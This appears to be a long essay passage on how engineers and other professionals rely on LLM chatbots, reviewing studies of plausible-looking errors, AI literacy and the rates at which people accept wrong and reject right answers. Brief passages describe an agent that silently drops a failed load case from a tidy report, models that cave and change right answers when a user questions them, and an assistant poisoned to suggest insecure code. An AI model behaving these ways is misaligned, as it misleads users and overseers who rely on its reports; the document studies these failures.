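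A finite element program normally stops with an error message if it can't find a load file. An agent with the same problem might deliver a tidy report on five load cases without mentioning the sixth, and the engineer would notice only if she counted them.

### Errors that look like good engineering

Chatbots can reproduce the form of an engineering document very well, which makes errors in the content harder to notice. Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trust at Your Own Peril* with documents for Bulldog, a fictional unmanned ground vehicle that the US Defense Acquisition University uses for teaching. They gave 52 prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude, each asking for a passage that experts had already written. An algorithm then scored the models' text from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembled the experts'.

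All three models scored zero with the loosest prompts and above 0.9 with the most specific ones, with Claude reaching 0.99. Telling the models how long each passage should be raised the scores most, so the increase is very weak evidence that the engineering is right.

Topcu and colleagues then compared Claude's passages with the experts' by hand and found three types of failure:

| Failure | Subject | Experts wrote | Claude wrote |
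|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements set too early | Environment | Comply with environmental laws and treaties | Operate from −20 to +60 °C, in sandstorms, rain, snow and fog |
| Estimates without a basis | Cost of one vehicle | At most $0.6 million | At most $383 million |
| Estimates without a basis | Total cost of ownership | At most $3,500 million | At most $25 million |
| Too much specified | Protecting forces | Detect more than 95% of mines | Limit the loss of "all protected items", including from disease and natural disasters |

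Some of these errors are easy to catch. By Claude's figures, one vehicle costs 15 times as much as buying and running the whole fleet, which anyone who reads the two passages together should notice. The temperature range is more dangerous because it looks reasonable. The sentence doesn't show whether −20 °C comes from a military standard, comes from an analysis of where the vehicle will operate, or has no source at all. If the team accepts it, designers may spend years working to meet a limit that nobody chose.

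The test was harder for the models because its prompts asked for costs "based on the information provided" when the background description contained none. The useful answer would have been that the information was missing, but Claude gave a figure and specified the fiscal year of the dollars. The environment prompt was also vague enough to mean either environmental law or the weather.

All three models are obsolete, but the September 2026 results suggest that at least one of these weaknesses, specifying too much, has lasted. Opus 4.7 never flagged requirements that the system didn't need, and a chatbot with this weakness would review its own drafts poorly.

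Calculations can hide errors in a similar way. In early 2025 Hope and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o and o1-preview to find the forces in a nine-member truss, a frame made of straight members. Both models found the right forces at the supports, then confused tension and compression. GPT-4o answered that one diagonal member carries 841 kilonewtons (kN) in tension, but it carries that force in compression. A slender member can buckle under a compressive force that it would easily carry in tension, so an engineer who trusted the answer could make the member far too thin. With more detailed instructions, o1-preview got the size of every force right but put a vertical member in compression, although a 600 kN load hangs from it.

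A quick check doesn't always catch such an error. The same researchers described a beam that extends past one of its supports, with the whole 40 kN load on the overhanging end. The load tips the beam about that support, so the correct support forces are 50 kN upwards and 10 kN downwards. GPT-4o answered 10 and 30, both upwards, and o1-preview answered 30 and 10. Each pair adds up to 40 kN, so an engineer who checked only that the supports balance the load would have accepted both answers. To find the error, she would also have had to check the turning forces.

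These results are old, and a current model would probably solve both problems if an engineer described them in words. Drawings may still be a weak point, as everyday pictures were in *Humanity's First Exam*. A customised version of ChatGPT scored 86% on Hope and colleagues' statics exam when the questions were text and 50% when they were images.

### Can a record of reliability replace understanding?

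Philosophers were arguing about opaque computation in computer simulations before chatbots existed. Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the parts of it that matter for justifying its results, and essentially opaque if human limits prevent that person from ever knowing them all. He argues that this changes what a user can know, because the user of a large simulation must base her knowledge on a process that no human being has surveyed. She can't see for herself why the result follows, as someone who works through a proof can.

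Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, accept that simulations are opaque but deny that users need to understand their inner workings to trust them. They draw on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People were justified in trusting their eyesight before anyone knew how the retina works. For a simulation, Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence that the process is reliable: verification and validation, tests of whether results hold under small changes, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán and Karin Jongsma later extended the argument to medical AI.

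Finite element programs do well on all four, so engineers who have never read the code can reasonably trust them. Chatbots do worse, starting with verification. Engineers verify a program by checking that it solves its equations correctly, but a chatbot has no stated equations for stress or cost to check. Engineers can still validate its answers against known cases.

Reliabilism has an old difficulty, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman called the generality problem in 1998. A track record has to belong to a particular type of process, but any single result belongs to many types, and each can have a different success rate. For a chatbot, the process could be "answers by Opus 4.7", "reviews of requirements by Opus 4.7" or "searches for unnecessary requirements by Opus 4.7". The median accuracy of its reviews was 74%, but its success rate at finding unnecessary requirements was zero. A reviewer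 who never flagged anything would also have scored about 74%, because that was the share of "no fault" judgements in the answer key.

Durán and Formanek could answer that this only shows how narrow the record has to be. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues built an agent of this kind at GKN Aerospace, a maker of jet engine parts, to prepare load data for a stress analysis. The model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the company's written procedure and planned the work, while verified programs did the engineering calculations. The researchers changed the input data, for instance by switching from metric to imperial units, in ways that would break an ordinary script or, worse, produce wrong loads without warning. The agent handled every change correctly in all ten runs.

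Ten passes out of ten are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, because a process that succeeds only 74% of the time would still pass ten times in a row about once in 20 attempts. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues borrow a standard from aerospace materials testing, under which a company needs 29 passes in a row to be 95% confident of a success rate of at least 90%, and 299 for a rate of at least 99%. They recommend at least ten passes before an agent goes into use, reasoning that an engineer still reviews the output. They expect a real application to need hundreds of test cases. With 200 cases, meeting the 99% standard on each would take almost 60,000 runs, and the company would have to repeat the tests whenever the model, the instructions or the tools changed.

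Pradas-Gómez and colleagues argue that engineers should judge such agents by these tests and stop expecting them to behave like deterministic software. They cite John von Neumann, who showed in 1956 that redundancy can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts. If a model misses a fault in half of its runs, three independent runs will all miss it only one time in eight. But redundancy works this way only when the failures are independent, and for the unnecessary requirements, 100 runs were no better than one.

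So the reliabilist reply works for chatbots only under certain conditions, which a company can meet if it uses a fixed model for a narrow, repeated task. An engineer doesn't meet them when she types an unusual question into whatever version the vendor is running that day. She is in a similar position with a new colleague, whose brain she can't inspect either, but his abilities seldom change overnight, and she can ask him to sign his work.

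Humphreys' concern also applies where there is no record. An engineer can use a finite element program on a bridge unlike any that exists, because she knows which equations it solves and has reason to think they hold for the new bridge too. A record is evidence only about cases similar to the ones in it, and without knowing how a chatbot reaches its answers, she can't tell which cases count as similar.

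## Does knowing how language models work help people spot their errors?

Suppose a structural engineer asks a chatbot for the largest bending moment in a steel beam that spans 6 metres and carries 10 kilonewtons per metre. The chatbot answers 30 kilonewton-metres and gives the formula *wL*²/12, where *w* is the load per metre and *L* is the span. The arithmetic is right and the formula is real, but the formula applies to a beam whose ends can't rotate. This beam simply rests on its supports, so the correct formula is *wL*²/8 and the moment is 45 kilonewton-metres.

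Four kinds of knowledge could help her with this answer:

| Kind of knowledge | Example | What she can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The model's architecture | It predicts one token at a time | Any answer could be wrong |
| The model's behaviour | It often confuses support conditions | Answers of this type need checking |
| The subject | Bending depends on how the ends are held | This answer is wrong |
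| Her own limits | She hasn't designed a beam for ten years | She should look up the formula or ask a colleague |

Knowing a language model's architecture gives an engineer a reason to doubt all its answers equally. If she responds by rejecting more answers, she will reject more wrong ones but also more right ones. Her judgement improves only if she gets better at telling them apart. As with Schemmer and colleagues' two rates, if she can't tell them apart, the share of right answers she accepts and the share of wrong answers she rejects add up to about 100%, however trusting she is. Even if she gets no better at spotting errors, lower trust can still help when a missed error does far more harm than a needless check.

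### Technical knowledge and trust

*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two thirds of them computer scientists, and found that those who said they understood how LLMs work trusted ChatGPT slightly less. On a scale from 1 to 5, these 46 students gave it an average trust rating of 3.06, compared with 3.35 among the rest. Trust varied more with frequency of use. The 75 students who used ChatGPT more than once a week averaged 3.43, and the other 40 averaged 2.85.

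The result for understanding is fragile because it only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.049). Computer science students, who presumably know more about the technology, trusted ChatGPT about as much as other students did. One interview also suggests a different explanation. A postgraduate in biomedical AI attributed his caution to his technical knowledge, but he also said he lost trust when he looked up ChatGPT's references and found that they didn't exist. People without technical knowledge can discover this in the same way.

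People may not know how much they know, so self-reported understanding is a weak measure. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) used tests instead in six of their seven studies. In one, 234 undergraduates answered 25 questions about AI and then rated how far they would let a chatbot do four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submit its text as written). Students who got ten more questions right gave ratings about half a point lower.

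Tully and colleagues explain this by suggesting that AI seems less magical to people who understand it. People who know little about AI are more likely to be awed when it writes a poem, and the awe makes them want to use it, even though they don't consider it more capable. In another of the studies, with 1,000 people, those with lower test scores rated AI as less capable and feared it more.

For much engineering work, people who know more about AI may be keener to use it. In the last study, 1,006 people said whether they would prefer AI or a human to do certain tasks. People who knew less about AI were keener to use it for tasks that seemed to need human qualities, such as emotions or a sense of humour, while people who knew more were keener to use it for tasks that needed only abilities people and machines share, such as logic or computation. An engineer who studies LLMs might therefore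 become more willing to use one for a cable calculation and less willing to use one for a letter to a client.

The Edinburgh survey and the research by Tully and colleagues measured attitudes. Neither tested whether people who knew more about AI were better at noticing a wrong answer.

### Technical knowledge and overconfidence

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing this in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*. They had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT-4o's help. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 correct answers, leaving about six errors to catch. The participants averaged 13.0, slightly worse than if they had copied every answer, but thought they had scored 16.5 on average.

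People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly did no better on the test (*r* = −0.06), but they overestimated their scores by more (*r* = 0.21). The correlations were almost the same (−0.04 and 0.20) in a second study, in which 245 people used ChatGPT and expected a bonus for estimating their score accurately.

Fernandes and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each answer, which matters because an engineer with little time will check the answers she is least sure of. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, that person was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the second study, confidence was a worse guide to correctness for people who rated their technical understanding higher (*r* = −0.21). The first study found only weak evidence of this, which could be due to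 chance.

These correlations are small. A correlation of 0.2 means that technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the differences in overestimation. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and people who overrate what they know about AI may overrate their test scores for the same reason. Overestimation isn't limited to chatbot users either, since a group that worked without AI in the second study also overestimated by about four points. Still, if technical understanding were a strong defence against wrong answers, it should have raised scores at least a little. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI.

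Knowing the limits of language models doesn't help people unless they act on that knowledge. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied people who searched for information with a chatbot and had fact-checking tools available. Some always checked and others never did, and whether they checked depended mainly on the person.

### Generalising from one answer to the next

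Engineers can't test a chatbot on every question, so they try a few and guess from the results where else it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people make these guesses. They asked people recruited online how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and then asked again about the first. They collected 18,972 such examples across 79 kinds of task.

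For most random pairs of questions, seeing an LLM's answer to one didn't change how well people expected it to do on the other. When their expectations did change, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict. That model predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their expectations after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Difficulty also seemed to matter. People expected less of an LLM in chemistry after it got a basic question about colour wrong, but they expected no more of it after it got the question right.

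These are sensible ways to judge a person, but they often fail with an LLM. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, answered a question about how households divide extra income between spending and saving. People who saw its answer became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, yet it got a sum of small whole numbers wrong. It also worked out one footballer's position after a series of swaps, but failed to do the same for another player in an almost identical problem.

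Vafa and colleagues then used their predictions of people's beliefs to score eight LLMs. A model scored well if people would expect its right answers to be right and its wrong answers to be wrong. When both kinds of mistake counted equally, GPT-4 came first. It came last when the researchers assumed a cautious user who relies on a model only if she is at least 99% sure, which makes a wrong answer count 99 times as much as a right one. GPT-4 could do more than the other models, but its right answers made people too confident about its other answers.

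The models scored almost the same in that strict test, from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best. The test puts so much weight on wrong answers that the score is close to the average doubt people would have about them. People would therefore have given a typical wrong answer about a 60% chance of being right, whichever model wrote it. These models are old, and today's make fewer elementary mistakes, but users who see fewer mistakes also have less opportunity to learn where they occur.

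An engineer can go wrong with a chatbot by using reasoning that would be sound for a colleague. In an invented example, an electrical engineer supervises a new graduate who has just correctly calculated the fault current in an unbalanced network, which is hard. His next job, adding up the loads listed in a photograph of a distribution board's schedule, is easy. She could check his total in 10 minutes. If it is wrong and nobody notices, the redesign will take 300 minutes, so checking is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 1 in 30.

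Suppose half of all new graduates are careful and half are careless:

| | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the fault current right | 80% | 10% |
| Gets the total wrong | 0.5% | 10% |

Before she saw his fault calculation, the chance of a wrong total was 5.25%, the average of 0.5% and 10%, and she should have checked it. Now she can be 89% sure that he is careful, so the chance of a wrong total has dropped to about 1.6%, and she is right to skip the check.

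The next day a chatbot gets a similar fault current right, and she gives it a photograph of another schedule. If she reasons in the same way, she will skip the check again. But a chatbot's skill at fault calculations is weak evidence of how well it reads photographs. If it gets 10% of such totals wrong, skipping the check saves her 10 minutes but loses her 30 on average.

Knowing that chatbots are weak at interpreting pictures would correct this mistake, and she could have learned that from Kelly and colleagues' test of questions that people find easy. Knowing how a transformer works wouldn't help. An engineer may also make the opposite error and, after seeing a chatbot miscount the bolts in a photograph, stop using it for fatigue calculations that it does well.

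*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes that AI literacy programmes publish plain reports of how each model can be expected to behave, to correct such guesses. Knowing how a model behaves is more useful than knowing its architecture, but this knowledge goes out of date sooner. The reports would need frequent updates because a new version can do worse than the old one, as GPT-5.1 did in Shefa and colleagues' test.

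### Teaching people how models work and fail

Testing whether learning about LLMs makes people better at spotting errors takes an experiment, because a survey can't rule out that cautious people simply read more about AI. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly divided 36 final-year school students in Estonia into two groups. One group read a text on how ChatGPT predicts tokens, what its limitations are and how to use it wisely, while the other read only a short introduction. All the students then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, four of them wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

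| | Full text (19 students) | Introduction only (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Rejected wrong answers | 51.3% | 44.1% |
| Sum | 114.5% | 125.0% |

The text made students more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They may have got worse at it, but the group was too small to be sure. The only statistically significant change was that they accepted fewer right answers. For wrong answers, the data were consistent with anything from an improvement of 27 percentage points to a worsening of 13.

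Many of the students who rejected a wrong answer probably hadn't found the error. After rejecting an answer, students chose their own from four options. The two groups together rejected wrong answers 69 times but then chose the right one only 22 times, or 32%. Guessing would have given 25%. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones.

A longer course with practice had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French pupils aged 13 to 15 who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who hadn't. The workshop explained how LLMs produce text and why they make mistakes, and the pupils practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left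 out information the chatbot needed.

Among pupils who used an incomplete prompt, those from the workshop asked a follow-up question in 59.2% of cases, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their own final answers scored only slightly higher, at 11.4 points out of 20 compared with 10.3. Pupils' self-reported trust in AI and self-reported knowledge of its limits predicted neither their behaviour nor their scores.

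The workshop may have succeeded because of the practice, the explanation of how LLMs work, or both, and the experiment can't show which. The errors may also have been easier to notice than the ones in the Estonian puzzles, since an incomplete prompt tends to produce a vague answer. Which classes attended depended on school timetables, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments that also had better results than theirs, though with simulated AI systems instead of chatbots. In 2021 Chiang and Yin found that people accepted bad advice less often after reading a short warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. In 2023 Morrill and Noetel reported that a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Chiang and Yin's warning taught people about a specific weakness that they could look for in their task.

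Engineering and computing courses have begun to teach how language models work, but usually without a comparison group to test whether the lessons help. At Virginia Tech, 211 computer science students learned how LLMs work and reported after seven assignments how they had checked the output. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields*, Nizamani, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that most students used several methods, testing more on structured tasks and searching the web more on open-ended ones. Students without the lessons might have done the same, and checking an answer doesn't always reveal its errors.

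Researchers have therefore barely tested whether learning how LLMs work *causes* people to catch more errors. The experiments in Estonia and France involved a total of 152 school pupils and no engineers. A better experiment would randomly assign engineers to a lesson on architecture, a lesson on the model's known failures in their own field, or no lesson. Researchers would then give them a mixture of right and wrong answers and count how many of each they accepted. Based on the evidence so far, the lesson on failures would probably help more than the one on architecture.

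### Subject expertise and its limits

To find the error in the beam calculation, the engineer has to know that supports affect bending. Of the four kinds of knowledge, only subject expertise can show that a particular answer is wrong, so it is probably the main way engineers catch errors. Nizamani and colleagues cite a study by Singh and others that supports this. In that study, how well people evaluated a chatbot's output depended heavily on whether they knew enough about the subject. Their self-reported awareness of their own thinking did not reliably predict how much they trusted the output.

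Experts still miss errors. The management consultants in the Boston Consulting Group experiment did worse with GPT-4 than without it on a problem from their own line of work. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% of them did. The researchers randomly chose some to receive suggestions that contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Those physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than colleagues who received error-free suggestions.

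All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course helped. Physicians without it might have done even worse. Part of the difference may also be because correct suggestions helped the other group. But medical knowledge and AI literacy together did not fully protect these physicians.

Expertise is also narrow. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert in the right speciality could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialities would need considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with web search and other tools, got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Checking such an answer by redoing the calculation could take a specialist about a day, and a physicist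 in another speciality may not be able to check it at all.

A model's answer can differ from the expert's without being wrong. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found two problems whose conventions weren't fully specified, so they accepted answers that followed different ones.

How an expert should react when a model disagrees with her depends on how often each of them is wrong. Suppose she makes a mistake in 5% of such calculations, independently of the model. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, as GPT-6 Astra was, they will disagree on about 7 problems in 100, and the model will be right on roughly 5 of those, so if she always trusted her own answer, she would usually choose the wrong one. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, got only 54% of the same problems right. She would disagree with it on almost half of the problems, and she would be right in about nine out of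 ten of those disagreements.

These problems were well defined, each had a single answer that could be checked, and the model had all the information it needed. An engineer often has to decide first which loads apply or whether a soil test is reliable, and a model's record on clear calculations is little evidence of how well it makes those judgments. But if an engineer's calculation gives a different result from a strong model's, she has good reason to look for the step where they differ before rejecting the model's answer.

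## How often do professionals accept wrong answers and reject right ones?

In a survey of 119 software practitioners in 17 countries, most said they review a chatbot's code before using it, but many also said they ask the chatbot before they open the documentation or talk to a colleague. De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) reported the survey in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*. They recruited mainly through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and discarded respondents who failed screening questions or contradicted themselves. Data scientists were the largest group, with 34 people. The anonymous questionnaire, published in August 2026, had 18 questions about habits and two open ones.

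Only a minority of respondents would be comfortable putting LLM-generated code into a live system without human review, and a smaller group would do so for non-critical tasks. But about half often or very often prioritized LLMs over documentation or discussions with peers. Senior engineers did this less than junior and mid-level engineers. In the open answers, 19 people described an LLM as their preferred source of help. One of them said that if it stopped working, they would wait for it to come back rather than look elsewhere.

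de Souza Santos and colleagues conclude that these engineers overrely less by accepting outputs blindly than by where they look for information. Under the strict definition, asking a chatbot first isn't overreliance, since its answer may be right and the engineer may check it. The habit still makes errors harder to catch, because an engineer who hasn't read the manual won't notice when the chatbot contradicts it. Developers had a similar problem before chatbots. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, cite a laboratory study of 54 Android developers by Acar and others. Those who looked things up on Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books.

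The survey's frequency figures are probably too high. On most of the ten questions about signs of addiction, such as irritability when an LLM is unavailable, more than half of the respondents answered "often" or "very often". Yet when asked what would happen if they arrived at work and had no LLM, 35 of the 119 expected little or no effect, and only a few mentioned an emotional reaction. The answers about reviewing code may make respondents look more careful than they are, because few professionals like to admit that they would ship code nobody has read. The survey also can't show how many errors these engineers catch when they do check.

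### Do AI assistants make code less secure?

Security is a hard test of how well developers check code, because insecure code usually works. A developer who runs a program to see whether it does its job won't learn whether an attacker could break into it.

In an influential early experiment, Perry and others had 47 students and professionals write code, some with help from Codex, an OpenAI coding model. People with access to the assistant wrote less secure code than people without it, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Participants with security experience were less likely to trust the output and copy it.

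Other early experiments were less alarming. Sandoval and others had 58 students write a shopping list program and found that critical security bugs were at most 10% more frequent with Codex than without it. Asare and others tested 25 students and professionals with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into code editors. Code written with Copilot was more secure on the more complex problem, but there was no difference on the easier one.

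Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, gave 44 Java developers, all professionals, two tasks: opening an encrypted connection to a server, and writing the sign-in step for an app that counts a user's unread Gmail messages. Each developer did one task with Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4o, and the other without AI. With Copilot, developers' code was more likely to work, but it wasn't significantly more secure, and Copilot did not lead them to fully secure solutions. Many developers did not realise their finished code was insecure.

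All 44 participants knew that the researchers would assess security, but only two mentioned it in their prompts. Assistants tend to leave out security measures unless asked for them, according to *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), for which researchers interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them code. Developers can easily miss such omissions when they read the code.

Jost and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 159 developers, most of them freelancers or employed in industry. They had the developers build a small Python website where users could log in and save a list of links. One group worked without AI, one used the free version of Google's Gemini, and one used the paid version. The researchers checked the code for five common weaknesses, such as badly stored passwords. Security did not differ significantly between the three groups, but developers with more programming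 experience wrote more secure code. The sample gave an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, so the study could have missed a small one.

The newer experiments therefore don't confirm that assistants make code less secure, though Mousavi and colleagues found the same overconfidence among developers that Perry and colleagues did. The experiments also show why overreliance is hard to measure in programming. A developer who accepts insecure code from Copilot has accepted a wrong output, but she might have written equally insecure code herself. To tell whether the assistant misled her, researchers would need to know what she would have written without it. Both experiments also used models much weaker than today's.

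Agents make this even harder to measure, because they hand over whole changes instead of single suggestions. Chen and Stratton analysed company records and found that reviewers sent back a larger share of code updates after firms adopted agents. That suggests reviewers were catching problems, but the records can't show how many they missed, or how many of the rejected updates were fine.

### Physicians who were right, wrong and misled

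Chanda and colleagues measured both kinds of error in 46 physicians from 21 countries who treat skin conditions. Of the 43 who had finished specialist training, 20 had at least ten years' experience since.

Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, the physician saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and passes what it finds to an LLM (Llama-4 Scout). The physician judged whether each cited text supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer. CORA's errors were its own, not planted by the researchers, and the invitation didn't warn the physicians about them.

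Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across the 736 decisions. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The published counts are enough to work out how this happened:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
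| | | 736 | 608 |

Physicians who had been wrong adopted CORA's right advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%), a share called the RAIR. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own right answers in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%), a share called the RSR.

When physicians started with a wrong answer, CORA gave the right one four times out of five. They adopted it in about two thirds of those cases, so they corrected 51% of their wrong answers overall. When physicians started with the right answer, CORA contradicted it with a wrong one in only 9% of cases, and they accepted the wrong answer in about a third of those. Including a few other changes of mind, physicians abandoned 23 of their 521 right answers, or about 4%.

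CORA thus corrected many more errors than it caused, even though the two rates are almost equal. The rates measure how physicians responded to disagreement, but the amount of good or harm also depended on how often each kind of disagreement occurred.

Underreliance led these physicians to more wrong answers than overreliance did. If they had always sided with whichever answer was right, they would have finished with 692 right answers instead of 608. Of the 84 they missed, they rejected right advice in 61 and gave up a right answer for CORA's wrong one in 17. In the other six, which neither rate includes, the physician and CORA had agreed on the right answer, but the physician changed it anyway.

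If the physicians had copied every one of CORA's answers, they would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than they did. They therefore fail Schemmer and colleagues' strict test, which requires a person and a machine to do better together than either does alone. Their judgement still helped, because they would have finished with about 22 fewer right answers if they had switched to CORA's answers just as often but at random.

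The figure for overreliance is much less certain than the one for underreliance. It rests on only 48 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 51.0% to 78.4%, compared with 56.9% to 71.4% for the RAIR. There was also no group that simply thought about each question again without CORA, so part of the improvement may come from having a second look. The physicians had to judge every cited text before they could give a final answer, which is probably more checking than most people do at work. (How the citations affected their decisions is a matter for the next section.)

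### How often do scientists question an answer?

Company logs record the behaviour of far more people than experiments do, but they don't show who was right. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists, including engineers, who had free access to ChatGPT through an OpenAI programme. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. For the same type of task, they followed up more often when a request needed more scientific expertise.

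OpenAI has an interest in these results because it sells ChatGPT and benefits if scientists appear to use it carefully. Two of the three researchers are affiliated with the company, and the third is a contractor there.

*科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, reports that scientists followed up on 34% of requests for writing research software, the activity closest to software engineering. The rate was also 34% for analysing evidence and theory, and 38% for writing and communication.

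A follow-up is only a rough sign of checking. A scientist who asks for a shorter paragraph has followed up without checking anything, which may be why writing has the highest rate of follow-ups. A scientist who runs the code, repeats a calculation on paper or looks up a source has checked the answer without sending a message. Scientists seem to do a lot of this unrecorded checking, because 45.4% of respondents to a survey about the programme named the time spent checking and correcting output as a difficulty, more than named any other. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) report in *AI in Science* that Google's researchers also found substantial demand for verification when they surveyed more than 600 scientists.

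*58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports two further problems raised by critics quoted in *Nature*. Software sorted the messages into categories, and to protect privacy, nobody read the messages to check the categories. The participants were also already interested in AI. A more basic limit is that the logs don't record which answers were wrong. Following up on a third of requests could be plenty if most of the answers that scientists left alone were right, but it was too little if the errors were among those answers.

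Asking the chatbot to check itself can also make things worse. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024) points out that LLMs often apologise and change a right answer when a user questions it. A scientist who asks "are you sure?" and gets a different answer still doesn't know which of the two is wrong.

### What a review of about fifty studies found

Passi and colleagues at Microsoft, which sells AI assistants, reviewed about 50 papers on how people rely on generative AI. Williams cites their review as evidence that researchers can measure appropriate reliance, though his own profession has hardly begun to. The review dates from March 2024, so it covers only old systems, but its main findings concern people more than models.

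The review lists three factors that affect overreliance. The first is expertise, since experts may have the knowledge to check an output, while novices probably need more help and reminders. The second is the type of interaction. A longer conversation can help people judge whether an answer is right, although the chatbot's tendency to back down makes this harder. The third is the type of task. College students accepted several incorrect Copilot suggestions because they didn't review them properly, while people who wrote advertisements with an LLM stayed close to its first draft and produced less varied texts.

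Passi and colleagues also explain that people check less than they should because generative AI quickly produces a lot of polished text, which takes effort to evaluate. People therefore often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy. In one experiment the review describes, people agreed with 61% of a model's incorrect outputs when they had no background information to check them against.

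Fok and Weld, whose work the review discusses, distinguish between judging a decision to rely on AI by its outcome and judging it by its strategy. Accepting a wrong answer always counts as overreliance if the decision is judged by its outcome. If it is judged by its strategy, accepting an answer is appropriate when the AI could be expected to do better than the user on that task. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI, the decision was a good one even if the AI happens to be wrong.

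An engineer needs to judge her decisions by both strategy and outcome. Strategy is the fairer test, because she can't know the outcome in advance. But the outcome determines whether the beam holds, and only outcomes can show whether her expectations about the chatbot were accurate.

### Why measured rates differ so much

The rates from three experiments show how widely the results vary:

| Participants and task | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
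|---|---|---|
| Physicians, skin conditions (Chanda and colleagues) | 64.3% | 64.6% |
| People recruited online, fake hotel reviews (Schemmer and colleagues) | 29.6% | 71.9% |
| School students given a short introduction, maths puzzles (Puppart and Aru) | 80.9% | 44.1% |

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. The figures for physicians and hotel reviews cover only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the machine's. The students saw ChatGPT's answer from the start, so their 80.9% includes answers they would have reached anyway. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the physicians finished with the right answer in 577 of the 644 cases in which CORA was right, or about 90%. Counting all of those cases would make the physicians seem far more willing to take good advice.

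The share of wrong advice also varied. It was half in the experiments with hotel reviews and puzzles, and 12.5% in the one with physicians. Researchers who choose or plant errors can collect plenty of data on overreliance, whereas Chanda and colleagues got only 48 useful cases out of 736. But a chatbot that is wrong half the time may make people more suspicious than one that is nearly always right.

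Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones, because models tend to make mistakes on questions that people also find hard. Before seeing any advice, the physicians correctly answered 73% of the questions that CORA got right, but only 52% of those it got wrong. If researchers plant errors evenly across easy and hard questions, participants who get wrong advice will know the right answer more often than they would in practice.

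For some dangers, though, planting errors is the only practical method. Jost and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Oh and others with 30 professional developers. Some used a "poisoned" assistant, which someone had tampered with to make it suggest insecure code, and these developers were more likely to write insecure code. The trial of 44 AI-trained physicians in the previous section also used planted errors. Such experiments show that professionals can be misled, but not how often it happens in ordinary work.

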